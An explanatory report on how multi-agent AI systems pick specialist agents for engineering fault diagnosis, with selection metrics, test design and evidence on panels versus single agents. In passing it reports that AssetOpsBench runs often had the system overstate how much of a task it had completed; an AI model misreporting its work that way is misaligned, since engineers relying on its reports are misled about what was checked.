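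The quality of the results can offset some of this bias, because completeness is part of the relevance score. But it has the smaller weight, and the judging model would have to detect that something was missing.

Kondapalli and colleagues compared their trained router with two larger general models, scoring how well the search results put the most relevant documents first on a scale from 0 to 1. Their router averaged 0.77, and the general models averaged 0.59 and 0.55. The router's lead was much larger on queries where the obvious specialist was a poor fit. For example, both general models sent a query about the structure of a protein to the genomics agent, while the router sent it to the academic agent, which covers the right literature. Leaving out a specialist that only looks suitable is useful, but a panel that has missed a specialist has the opposite problem.

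Engineering problems also give the system much less feedback to learn from. A language model can judge a search within seconds, whereas a replacement bracket may take months to crack. If nobody consults the vibration agent about cracked brackets, nobody can tell from the records whether it would have helped. *EvoRoute* reduces a similar problem by trying several models on the same task, which is practical when a trial costs a few cents.

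### Early recruitment systems

Several ideas in current systems date from 2023. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) gave one agent the role of a recruiter, which writes descriptions of the experts that a goal requires. Other agents then act as those experts. After each round, a person or another agent compares the result with the goal, and the recruiter can change the group in response. In one demonstration, agents advised on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, and new experts in a later round raised points that the first group had not.

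*AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a check before the work starts. A planner agent drafts the list of specialists, an observer agent reviews it for redundant or missing roles, and the two exchange suggestions over several rounds. A check like this might have caught the missing vibration specialist, although the observer is also a language model and reads the same problem statement as the planner.

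In *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that describing an agent as a specialist may not give it the matching ability, so they chose agents by how they performed in a trial run. The agents rate one another's answers, the software uses the ratings to calculate how much each agent contributed to the result, and the highest scorers form the team. While the team works, another language model ranks the responses and drops the weakest agents. The method can only choose among agents that took part in the trial. Peer ratings could also lower the score of a vibration agent that is right when the other three all attribute the problem to a thin plate.

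*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) varies the size of the panel. A moderator agent classifies a medical question as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter then provides a single primary care doctor, a multidisciplinary team or a series of teams. This saves computing on easy questions, but wrongly classifying a question as simple can prevent any discussion of it. An engineering system could easily make this mistake with a cracked bracket.

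### Creating specialists for the problem

Newer systems differ in how they create agents. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the coordinator specifies each new agent's instructions, context, tools and language model, so two agents can differ in all four. In *EffGen* (2026), a new agent runs on the same model as its parent and receives a generated role prompt. Depending on the settings, it may also inherit all the parent's tools and memory, in which case the two may differ in little besides the role prompt.

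As with the experts that Mitsubishi Electric's software generates, a model that doesn't connect a cracked bracket with vibration won't create a vibration specialist.

IBM has used created agents in industry since 2024. Its system, Auto-Q, helps data scientists who build models to monitor the health of equipment such as pumps and wind turbines. *Diversity Meets Relevancy* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user fills in a template with the equipment's name, the type of model they want and the data source. Auto-Q then sets up five agents: a data scientist, a subject matter expert, a question generator, a summariser and an agent that assigns questions.

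The subject matter expert writes a background document on the equipment's components and how they fail. The summariser shortens it, and the data scientist uses the summary to write questions. For each question, the assigning agent writes a brief opinion on how suitable each agent is and then chooses one or more to answer. The answers lead to further questions, and the cycle repeats. In a test with human evaluators, about 80 per cent of the assignments were correct.

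Auto-Q adapts its agents to the equipment, but uses the same five roles for a wind turbine and an air compressor. For failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), Constantinides and colleagues added agents for reliability engineers, mechanical engineers and quality control specialists. The software created these agents, but people had chosen the disciplines. This is probably safer for a familiar type of analysis, because the developers can check the list once instead of relying on a model to identify every discipline each time.

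### Changing the roster as the work proceeds

A roster chosen at the start reflects only what the user wrote, but the system has more information once an agent has analysed the problem. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a medical system that generates its first specialists from the question and can add more during the discussion. Supervising agents challenge the group's reasoning, look for gaps in its knowledge and decide whether to add another specialist. The system can add at most two specialists per turn and three per run, and the panel can never exceed five.

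A new member receives the discussion so far. This saves time but exposes the new member to any mistake the others have already made. In another version of the system, new members send separate assessments to the moderator instead of joining the shared discussion.

*Treadstone* (2026), a system for data analysis, lets the agents volunteer. Each agent scores how valuable its contribution would be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the highest scorer answers first. After seeing that answer, the others rescore their own contributions and join only if the new score passes a threshold for their role. Users and other agents can also call on an agent by name.

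In the bracket case, a vibration agent might give the original report a 4 and stay silent. After the materials agent writes that repeated loading caused fatigue, the vibration agent might raise its score to 8 and join. Because each agent judges its own usefulness, a low score or a high threshold can still exclude the right agent. Every agent also has to read every problem, which takes a lot of computation when the pool is large.

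Feng and colleagues compared routers that choose among language models and found that those working over several rounds did not consistently beat those that chose once. The extra rounds often added cost and redundant information.

### Three methods on the bracket report

Suppose the pool does contain a vibration agent, which its developer described as "analyses natural frequencies and resonance in mechanical systems". The maintenance engineer writes: "The 4 mm aluminium bracket that holds the electronics box on our pump skid has cracked after some months. The pump starts often. What caused this, and how do we fix it?"

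If an engineer's report doesn't contain "vibration", "resonance" or "natural frequency", a keyword rule that looks for those terms will leave out the vibration agent every time, unless someone changes the rule or the engineer changes the report.

Matching by embedding could find the vibration agent, because a pump is a mechanical system and so the report overlaps with the agent's description. But most of the report is about a cracked aluminium part, so the materials and structures agents will probably score higher. If the router takes the top three, that leaves one place for either the vibration agent or the manufacturing agent. The developer could improve the vibration agent's chances by rewriting its description as "investigates cracks in parts mounted on pumps and motors", though this wouldn't make the agent any better at its job.

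A language model has the best chance of the three, because it can reason that pumps shake and that a heavy box on a cantilever may resonate, but it could still list only the obvious disciplines. A better prompt would ask for a yes or no on every agent in the pool, with a reason, much as Auto-Q does for each question. The model would then have to address vibration, and if it decided against consulting the vibration agent, the engineer could read the reason and overrule it.

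## How often does the system choose the wrong specialists?

The error rate depends heavily on how many agents the system can choose from and how clearly the request points to the right ones. Published test results range from a health-advice system that picked exactly the right agents for 94 per cent of queries to an office assistant that found no suitable tool for almost a third of requests. A few tests come from physical engineering, but they don't measure how often a panel misses a discipline needed to diagnose a fault.

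### Precision and recall

Suppose the cracked bracket needs specialists in materials, structures, vibration and motor control. Motor control matters because the way the motor starts affects how hard the skid jolts. The system chooses specialists in materials, structures and manufacturing.

Precision is the share of the chosen agents that the problem needed. Here it is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the needed agents that the system chose, which is two out of four, or 50 per cent. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1:

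F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for this roster is 57 per cent. F1 is convenient, but it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, as the table shows.

| Roster | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, structures, manufacturing | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Materials, structures | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| All four needed disciplines and four others | 50% | 100% | 67% |

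If a problem needs four disciplines, including materials and structures, a roster of only those two gets the same F1 score as a roster of all four plus four unnecessary ones. The shorter roster is usually worse, so anyone comparing panels should check recall separately.

Precision and recall can both be high on a narrow task. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, the version that could choose several agents had 98 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall. It chose exactly the right set for 113 of the 120 queries.

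### An office assistant with 110 agents

In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested three language models on pools of increasing size, taken from the catalogue of an office assistant already in use. The smallest pool had 10 agents with 51 tools, and the full catalogue had 110 agents with 584 tools. The models chose individual tools, such as one of the Gmail agent's 15 or more actions.

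Another language model wrote 4,105 test requests. Some named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", and F1 on these stayed above 90 per cent at every size. Others only described the need, as in "email the team about Monday's deadline". Fault reports are nearly always of this second kind, since an engineer who knew to ask for a vibration specialist would have less need of a router. The table gives F1, in per cent, on requests that do not name a tool. Its last two columns come from a separate set of real requests.

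| Model | 51 tools | 584 tools | 584 tools, with shortlist | Real requests, 584 tools | Real requests, with shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 32.2 | 45.5 |

With GPT-5.4, F1 fell from 58 to 42 per cent as the catalogue grew. Precision fell from 68 to 60 per cent and recall from 55 to 37 per cent, so most of the loss came from the model leaving out valid tools. Gillespie and Perry also tracked 731 requests whose target tools were in the catalogue at every size. F1 on these requests fell by 15 points, so harder requests in the larger catalogues can't explain the drop.

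Recall can overstate the harm done by an office assistant's errors, because valid tools are often alternatives. If Gmail and Outlook can both send an email, a model that picks only Gmail has done the job but scores a recall of 50 per cent. The average number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew, and this alone would lower recall. A fairer measure of harm is the share of requests for which GPT-5.4 chose no correct tool, which was 31 per cent with the full catalogue. Disciplines in a fault diagnosis are rarely alternatives, because a structures agent cannot stand in for a vibration agent. A recall of 37 per cent would therefore be much more serious for an engineering panel than it was for this assistant.

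To find out why selection got worse, Gillespie and Perry gave the model a list of 20 tools that always included every valid one, with random tools filling the other places. F1 still fell from 79 to 69 per cent as the catalogue grew. They use the term "confusion gap" for this 10-point fall, in which the model is given the right tools and still chooses badly. Part of the fall again reflects the growing number of valid tools, but that growth can't explain why precision also fell in the ordinary runs.

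When real search software drew up the list of 20, F1 with the full catalogue was 52.5 per cent, about 16 points lower than with the perfect list. This retrieval gap is the part of the loss that a better search could recover.

With the full catalogue, the model's most common error was choosing a general-purpose agent, such as the general assistant or web search that were always in the pool, when the request belonged to a specific tool. This happened in 19 per cent of its choices. An engineering pool with a "general mechanical engineer" would risk the same error, because such an agent seems to fit almost every fault report. It can write plausibly about vibration without having the tools to calculate a natural frequency.

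Shortlisting helped all three models. The software compared embeddings of the request and the tools, then let the model choose from the 20 closest tools. With the full catalogue, this raised F1 by 10 to 11 points. With GPT-5.4, it cut absorption from 19 to 4 per cent of choices and the share of requests with no correct tool from 31 to about 20 per cent. But shortlisting also introduced a new kind of error, because for about 9 per cent of requests the shortlist left out the right tools and the model could not choose them.

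Accuracy depends heavily on how the software draws up the shortlist. A shortlist based on shared words lowered F1 to 33 per cent, below the score with no shortlist, because many office tools have the same vocabulary. When a model first chose a group of tools and then a tool within it, F1 was 48 per cent, and the first step found a right group only 83 per cent of the time. Matching the request to individual tools worked 2 to 4 points better than matching it to whole agents. *Agent-as-a-Graph* (2025) suggests that this is because a single description of an agent hides the details of what it can do. A developer could apply this to the vibration agent by listing "calculates natural frequencies" and "analyses accelerometer data" as separate entries.

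A shortlist adds little when a panel has only a dozen agents. Gillespie and Perry estimate that, for their catalogue, it becomes worthwhile at about 30. Selection can still be poor with a small pool, as F1 was only 58 to 66 per cent with 10 agents.

They also repeated the test on 1,435 requests from real users, which three trained linguists had labelled. Scores were lower, and even with shortlisting, only 60 per cent of the real requests received at least one correct tool, compared with 80 per cent of the artificial ones. Real users misspell words, write fragments and leave their meaning unclear. A supplier who tests a router on requests written by a language model will probably overestimate its accuracy. Newer models have replaced all three and may well score higher, but in this study the stronger models also lost accuracy as the catalogue grew.

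### High accuracy on unbalanced requests

A test can also make a router look more accurate than it is if most of the cases belong to one agent. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps engineers monitor computer systems. Its coordinator had to send each of 351 requests to one of four agents. Of these requests, 289 were for the agent that matches data fields between products, 30 for the agent that writes data queries, 29 for the agent that draws charts, and three for the agent that discards old monitoring records.

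A language model chose the right agent for 94.3 per cent of the requests. This result is less impressive given that a router that ignored the request and always chose the field-matching agent would be right 289 times out of 351, or 82 per cent of the time.

Siddharth and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the average of the agents' F1 scores, with each agent counting equally. The router that always makes the same choice scores about 0.90 for the field-matching agent and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is 0.23. The language model's macro-F1 was 0.83, much better than 0.23 but less impressive than its accuracy. Because one of the agents has only three requests, a single error can noticeably change this average.

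The keyword router was right more than 90 per cent of the time, mainly because nearly all the field-matching requests begin with "map". But it almost never sent a data query to the right agent. People tend to phrase these queries as "Show me ...", and the rules either sent them to the chart agent or did not route them at all. Overall accuracy can hide this failure, because a router could get all 30 data queries wrong and still reach 91 per cent.

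In a workshop where 90 of every 100 fault reports concern worn seals and 10 concern vibration, a router that never chooses the vibration agent can still be right 90 per cent of the time. A buyer should ask for the router's recall for each discipline and the number of cases used to calculate it.

In the deployed system, the keyword rules run first and the language model decides only when no rule applies, so a bad rule takes effect even when the model would have chosen correctly. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes agents for financial questions. Its keyword rules rejected a question about "share buybacks" as a request for investment advice until the developers made the rules match whole words. The rules chose the right route for 65 per cent of the test questions, compared with 85 per cent for another router. Siddharth and colleagues suggest giving the rules' results to the model as hints. For a panel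 that can choose several agents, it is safer to let rules add specialists but never exclude them.

Software both wrote these 351 requests and assigned the correct answers. Real operators' requests are likely to be less regular, so the scores may be too high for the same reason as in the office study.

### Tests closer to physical engineering

The published selection rate closest to physical engineering comes from research on catalysts. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its coordinator sent tasks to the right one of six agents 90 per cent of the time. The agents differ by activity, such as literature review, simulation and data analysis, so a request to run a simulation nearly names the agent it needs. A report of a cracked bracket gives much less indication of which specialist to choose, so a 10 per cent error rate on the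 easier task is not very reassuring. The system completed 97.5 per cent of its synthetic tasks and 91 per cent of the real ones. If all these rates cover the same tasks, it must have completed some of them with the wrong agent, so a finished answer is weak evidence of correct selection.

In civil engineering, Youwai, Phim and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Potential of Large Language Model-Based Router Multi-Agent Architectures*, built a router that sends a foundation problem to a specialist in either piles or shallow foundations. Their scores of 95 per cent for shallow foundations and 91 per cent for piles are for the design answers, not the router's choice of specialist. The test has only 27 cases, and the router only has to tell two types of foundation apart, not recognise when a problem needs three disciplines at once.

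*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of unnecessary agents on a system for chillers and air-handling units. The researchers added ten to the system's four real specialists and ran seven language models on 99 tasks. Each model's task-completion score changed by between −5 and +3 points. Some of the added agents were easy to reject, such as one for questions about staff leave, but others were close to the real work, such as one that estimates how long a machine will last. Unnecessary agents in a pool of this size therefore seem to do little harm. The test didn't measure what happens when a needed specialist is missing. For diagnosing faults, it would be more useful to remove one and check whether the others notice.

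*SPARC* (2026), a system that answers questions about electrical circuits, sometimes reads a circuit correctly and then chooses the wrong type of simulation. Its developers attribute this to gaps in the model's knowledge of electrical engineering, especially about when a component or a change over time can be ignored. Choosing specialists may be hard for a similar reason. A coordinator has to know something about vibration to decide whether a bracket needs a vibration specialist. It is therefore most likely to leave out a discipline it knows little about, which is where the panel most needs a specialist.

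### Why a missed specialist is usually worse

The engineer can see and ignore advice from an unnecessary specialist, but nothing in the answer signals that a necessary one is missing. In the bracket example, the materials, structures and manufacturing agents can each do their work correctly and still approve a thicker plate that resonates with the pump, because none of them has instructions or tools for checking the natural frequency.

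When a needed specialist is missing, the other agents cannot be relied on to say so. *AssetOpsBench* looked for new kinds of failure in 881 recorded runs and found 122 cases in which the system overstated how much of the task it had completed.

Small miss rates also add up. If a problem needs four disciplines and the system finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that it finds all four is

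0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

If a report needs four disciplines, a router with a recall of 90 per cent assembles the full team only 66 per cent of the time, assuming its misses are independent. They may not be, because one badly written report may cause several misses at once. The figure would be 90 per cent if all the misses fell on the same reports, and 60 per cent if no report had more than one. To assemble the full team 95 per cent of the time with independent misses, the router would have to find each discipline nearly 99 per cent of the time.

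An unnecessary specialist can occasionally do damage. An agent told to look for vibration problems may report one that doesn't exist, and a coordinator that gives every agent equal weight may then recommend dampers the engineer doesn't need. But the engineer can at least see the claim and question it.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a discipline checklist. It extends the prompt that asks for a yes or no on every agent by having the coordinator answer for each discipline on a fixed list, such as static load, vibration, temperature, corrosion, electrical supply, control and manufacturing, instead of for each agent in the pool. A checklist can't help with a discipline that its authors forgot, and a language model can always produce a plausible reason for answering "no".

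The system should also show the engineer which agents it rejected and why, though this only helps a reader who can spot a bad reason. Suppose the list includes the line "Vibration: not consulted, because the report mentions no shaking". Someone who has felt the pump shake can correct it, but someone who doesn't know that a thicker bracket vibrates at a different frequency may agree with it. The list also has to include disciplines that are missing from the pool, or it will look complete when it isn't.

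When a report is short, the coordinator's best response is often to ask a question. It could ask whether the bracket shakes visibly when the pump starts, or whether the crack began at a bolt hole, but it won't ask about vibration if it hasn't considered that possibility. In *AssetOpsBench*, letting the specialist agents ask the coordinator for clarification raised task completion from 59 to 66 per cent for one model. Those questions went to software, so the result is only indirect evidence for asking people.

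The system also needs a way to report that no suitable agent exists. Otherwise, the router has to pick the nearest match, which will often be a general-purpose agent. A developer might set a minimum confidence score, but such scores are hard to interpret. In *FinVeriQA*, the router's average confidence on a set of ten price questions was only 0.68, yet it chose the right route for all ten. It also chose the right route for two other questions, with a confidence of 0.87, but the resulting answers were about the wrong company. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which the coordinator reads the agents' descriptions and also probes the contents of their knowledge bases. This could reveal that the "vibration specialist" has no documents on pumps, although having relevant documents doesn't make an agent competent.

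A second selection after the first analysis can also help, as in the systems that change the roster during the work. The search router that Kondapalli and colleagues trained can redirect a query when a chosen specialist returns poor results. This works well for replacing a wrong specialist but poorly for finding a missing one, because the agents already on the roster may be producing good work. The second selection should therefore happen every time, even when the first answers look strong. Even then, if the materials agent attributes the problem to a bad batch of aluminium, the coordinator has little reason to consider vibration.

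A firm with a small pool of agents can also consult all of them on every serious fault, though this takes more computing and reading time.

### Testing selection on closed cases

A firm probably has a record of faults that its engineers have already solved, so it doesn't have to rely on figures from office software. It can run the old reports through the system and compare the specialists the system selects with the disciplines each case turned out to need. The test takes little compute because only the selection step has to run.

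Preparing the test takes more care. The system should receive only what the engineer wrote at the start. Two experienced engineers should separately list the disciplines each case needs before they see the system's choices, then settle their differences. They should prefer cases in which the repair has held or a measurement confirmed the cause. Otherwise the test can repeat an old mistake. If nobody consulted a vibration engineer at the time, the file may read "fatigue, bracket replaced", and a roster without that specialist may then count as correct. A few cases should require a discipline missing from the pool, to check whether the system reports the gap.

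For each case, the firm records every specialist the system missed and every one it added unnecessarily. It can then calculate recall for each discipline and the miss rate, the share of cases where the roster lacked at least one needed specialist.

Suppose the system misses nothing in 60 cases. This does not show that it never misses. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5 per cent and 60 cases, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. A system that misses a specialist in one case out of 20 could therefore pass the test by luck, though not often. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

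highest plausible miss rate after no misses in n cases ≈ 3 / n (at 95 per cent confidence)

With 60 cases, the limit is 5 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the firm would need about 300 cases without a miss. If 12 of the 60 cases involved vibration, the limit for that discipline would be 25 per cent, which is too high to be very reassuring.

Some published tests are smaller still. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model made no errors on 26 expert-labelled cases in any of three passes. Repeating the cases tests consistency rather than coverage, so the sample size is still 26, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12 per cent on the error rate. The researchers describe the test as a focused diagnostic and want a larger one.

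The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones. In a competition based on *AssetOpsBench*, teams developed their systems on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then tested them on 11 hidden tasks involving other types of equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average planning score fell from 54 per cent on the public tasks to 43 per cent on the hidden ones. In the execution contest, the, public leader's score fell from 73 to 45 per cent, though chance may explain part of this drop because each task was worth 9 points. Still, a firm should keep some cases away from whoever writes the prompts and agent descriptions.

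The firm should keep the test and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. Siddharth and colleagues had to move every agent to a new model within about a year because the provider withdrew the old ones. They warn that prompts written for one model can fail silently with another.

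## Does a panel of specialists do better than one general model?

Choosing the right specialists matters only if the panel does better than one general model. Comparing a panel with a plain chatbot doesn't settle this, because the panel usually has several agents with expert titles, as well as documents and software that the chatbot lacks. Any of these differences could explain a better result, but only the number of agents is a reason to build a panel. A user can give any chatbot an expert title with one line of text, and a single agent can run a structural solver as easily as a structures agent can.

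### What an expert title changes

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of expert titles alone. They gave nine open models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, with and without lines such as "You are an expert in engineering". On most tasks, the title either raised accuracy or made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B responded particularly well to titles tailored to each question. These never made it significantly less accurate, and one type improved its accuracy on 37 per cent of the tasks.

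Physics and engineering were exceptions. An expert title either lowered scores on these subjects or failed to raise them. The engineering task has 969 exam questions, which are very different from fault reports, but one would expect an "expert in engineering" to do well on them.

The field named in the title also made little difference. On most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well. Each step towards the right field added only 0.2 percentage points on average. Irrelevant details could lower accuracy by more than a relevant title raised it. In the worst case, giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. A developer who adds a name and a personality to the vibration agent therefore takes a small risk for no benefit.

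*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a small model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least three. Without a persona, it correctly counted only one of the 36 possible rolls as falling short and answered 35/36, but with a mathematician's persona it counted nine.

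As a possible explanation, Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Persona length may partly explain why their results are worse than those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who mostly used a single line.

In the same experiments, personas did raise scores on other tasks, by about 0.6 points out of 10 for extracting information from a text and for written answers on science and technology. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format, which better fit the grading by another language model, and not to any added facts. A panel's report can therefore look more expert than a chatbot's answer without being more accurate.

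Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on longer answers. They collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a copy of each without the role. With the role, most models' answers showed more expert depth, meaning better priorities and more awareness of trade-offs and special cases. The gain was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 18 to 20 for four Qwen models, but only 1 point for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites a December 2025 report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, whose title states that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy.

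In one of their examples, the request was for a method, with computer code, to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain request produced a generic prediction method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer also included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model evidently had this information already, and the role helped to bring it out. Similarly, adding the title "vibration engineer" to a request about a cracked bracket might prompt a model to mention resonance when the plain request would not.

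But in all eight models, the role also lowered strict compliance with instructions by 17 to 30 points. Ji and colleagues used instructions that software can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden word. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with engineering limits. If it does, an agent given a role might overlook the requirement that the new bracket fit the existing bolt holes.

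The roles also led to slightly more unsupported details in most of the models, mainly because the answers were longer. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 such details from the largest Qwen model and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were named people, products or institutions. An engineer therefore has reason to be wary when a "vibration specialist" quotes a damping ratio to two decimal places without a source. It is unclear whether the roles made the answers more correct, because whether they scored better or worse depended on which model judged them.

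*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods built on expert roles with more general ones on questions about finance and management. The two expert-role methods scored 0.684 and 0.613 out of 1. The best general method, which builds up a playbook of procedures from its earlier successes, scored 0.725. The methods differ in much more than their use of roles, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of roles alone, but it does show that expert roles can't replace a good working method.

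Yang and colleagues then let software choose a method for each question according to features such as its difficulty, the skill it tests and whether it includes a table. This raised the score by 0.4 points to 0.729, a gain they call modest. The result suggests that most of the benefit came from having one good general method, and that choosing a method for each question added little.

### What documents and tools add

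The case for giving agents documents and tools is much stronger than the case for giving them titles. In the example of the hot titanium alloy, a database corrected an error that no title could have corrected. It is still uncertain whether dividing the tools among several agents helps.

Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, provide a rare comparison on an engineering problem. Water carries heat away from the fuel rods in a nuclear reactor. Above a certain heat flux (the rate of heat flow per square metre of surface), this cooling deteriorates sharply and the rods can overheat. Liu and colleagues gave two agent systems about 24,600 measurements of this critical heat flux and software to write and run Python programs. Each system had to build a set of neural networks to predict the critical heat flux and estimate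 each prediction's uncertainty.

One system was a small team with a supervisor, a coding agent and an agent that repairs faulty code. The other was a single agent that did all of this one step at a time. Liu and colleagues ran each system ten times, and all 20 runs finished. The table gives prediction error as root-mean-square error (a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight), in kilowatts per square metre.

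| | Team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 250.4 | 251.1 |
| Best run | 230.2 | 234.4 |
| Worst run | 301.9 | 293.4 |
| Runs without a software error | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average tokens used | 11,287 | 35,311 |

The two systems were equally accurate for practical purposes. Their averages differ by 0.7, while runs of the same system differ by up to 70, and a difference of one run without a software error could easily be luck. The clear difference is that the team used about a third as many tokens. The single agent's software put the task, the list of tools and the recent history back into the prompt at every step, whereas the team's supervisor sent the coding agent only what it needed for the next script. Liu and colleagues think the team's strength is its orderly division of work, while the single agent's is its freedom to change its plan when something unexpected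 happens.

They also conclude that both systems came close to a model that human experts developed, which had an error of 228.9. This comparison favours the systems because it uses each one's best run out of ten. An engineer who runs either system once should expect a result nearer the average, which is 9 to 10 per cent worse than the experts' model.

The study is stronger evidence for giving agents tools than for using a team of them. Neither system could have fitted a neural network to thousands of measurements without running code, and with the same data and similar tools, one agent did as well as several. But the team's members specialised in steps of a programming job, not in boiling or reactor design, so the study leaves open whether agents from different disciplines would have helped. The experts' model and the team's were both less accurate at low coolant flow, and if that was because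 data were missing, giving the agents different specialisms would not have supplied them.

### What several agents add

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The revised version covers 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising agents. One of the five is a single agent. In the other four, several agents work independently, report to a coordinator, debate with one another, or have both a coordinator and some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

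The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and the relative change in that rate with two of the team arrangements. In financial analysis, for example, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent (28 percentage points).

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Change with a coordinator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
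| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Across all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but this combines a large gain on one kind of work with a large loss on another. The average would have been higher if the study had included a second set of financial tasks.

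The contrast arises mainly because tasks differ in decomposability, or how far they split into parts that agents can work on separately. To analyse a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third examines its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and may run out of budget before it finishes.

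The Minecraft tasks are different. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting. The first two added almost nothing, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, but their messages used up budget that the team needed for thinking. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, since the financial tasks score 0.41 on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale and the Minecraft tasks score 0.42.

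Teams also use more tokens than the equal budgets suggest. Averaged over all the tasks, a team with a coordinator succeeded about as often as a single agent (46.3 against 46.6 per cent) but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. It must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because messages between agents were not counted in the reasoning budget. The team in the heat-flux study was the cheaper option, but its agents exchanged short work orders instead of rounds of discussion.

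### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and they put the turning point at a success rate of about 45 per cent. It comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the part that concerns the number of agents is

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × z

Here z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive when z is low and falls to zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

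The general idea makes sense because a team has less room to improve on a single agent that already succeeds often. Even a perfect team would raise a 63 per cent success rate by only 59 per cent in relative terms, but it would almost triple a 35 per cent rate. The rule also held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

The exact figure of 45 per cent is less certain, because the 0.040 in the equation is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the true turning point could be well above or below it. The other term, 0.236, was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Some results also don't fit the pattern. On the workplace tasks, a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, yet agents that debated still did about 6 per cent better. On the command-line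 tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, but a team with a coordinator did much worse.

The full equation picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations the researchers set aside for testing. But those came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates is much harder on a new kind of task, which is what an engineering firm's problems are. The 45 per cent threshold is a useful reminder to check how well one agent does before adding more, but I would not treat it as a design rule.

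### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents gave wrong answers 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents in this study already failed on 53.4 per cent of the tasks, and 17 times that is more than 900 per cent.

The two figures estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails, and Kim and colleagues derived them from the tokens in the records of each run. For wrong answers, they use a separate measure:

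task-level error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

One estimate is that panels fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single model. The study's average success rates imply failure rates of 53.4% for a single model, 63.0% for independent agents and 53.7% for a team with a coordinator. Independent agents therefore failed only about a fifth more often than a single model (a ratio of 1.18), and the coordinated team failed at nearly the same rate (1.01).

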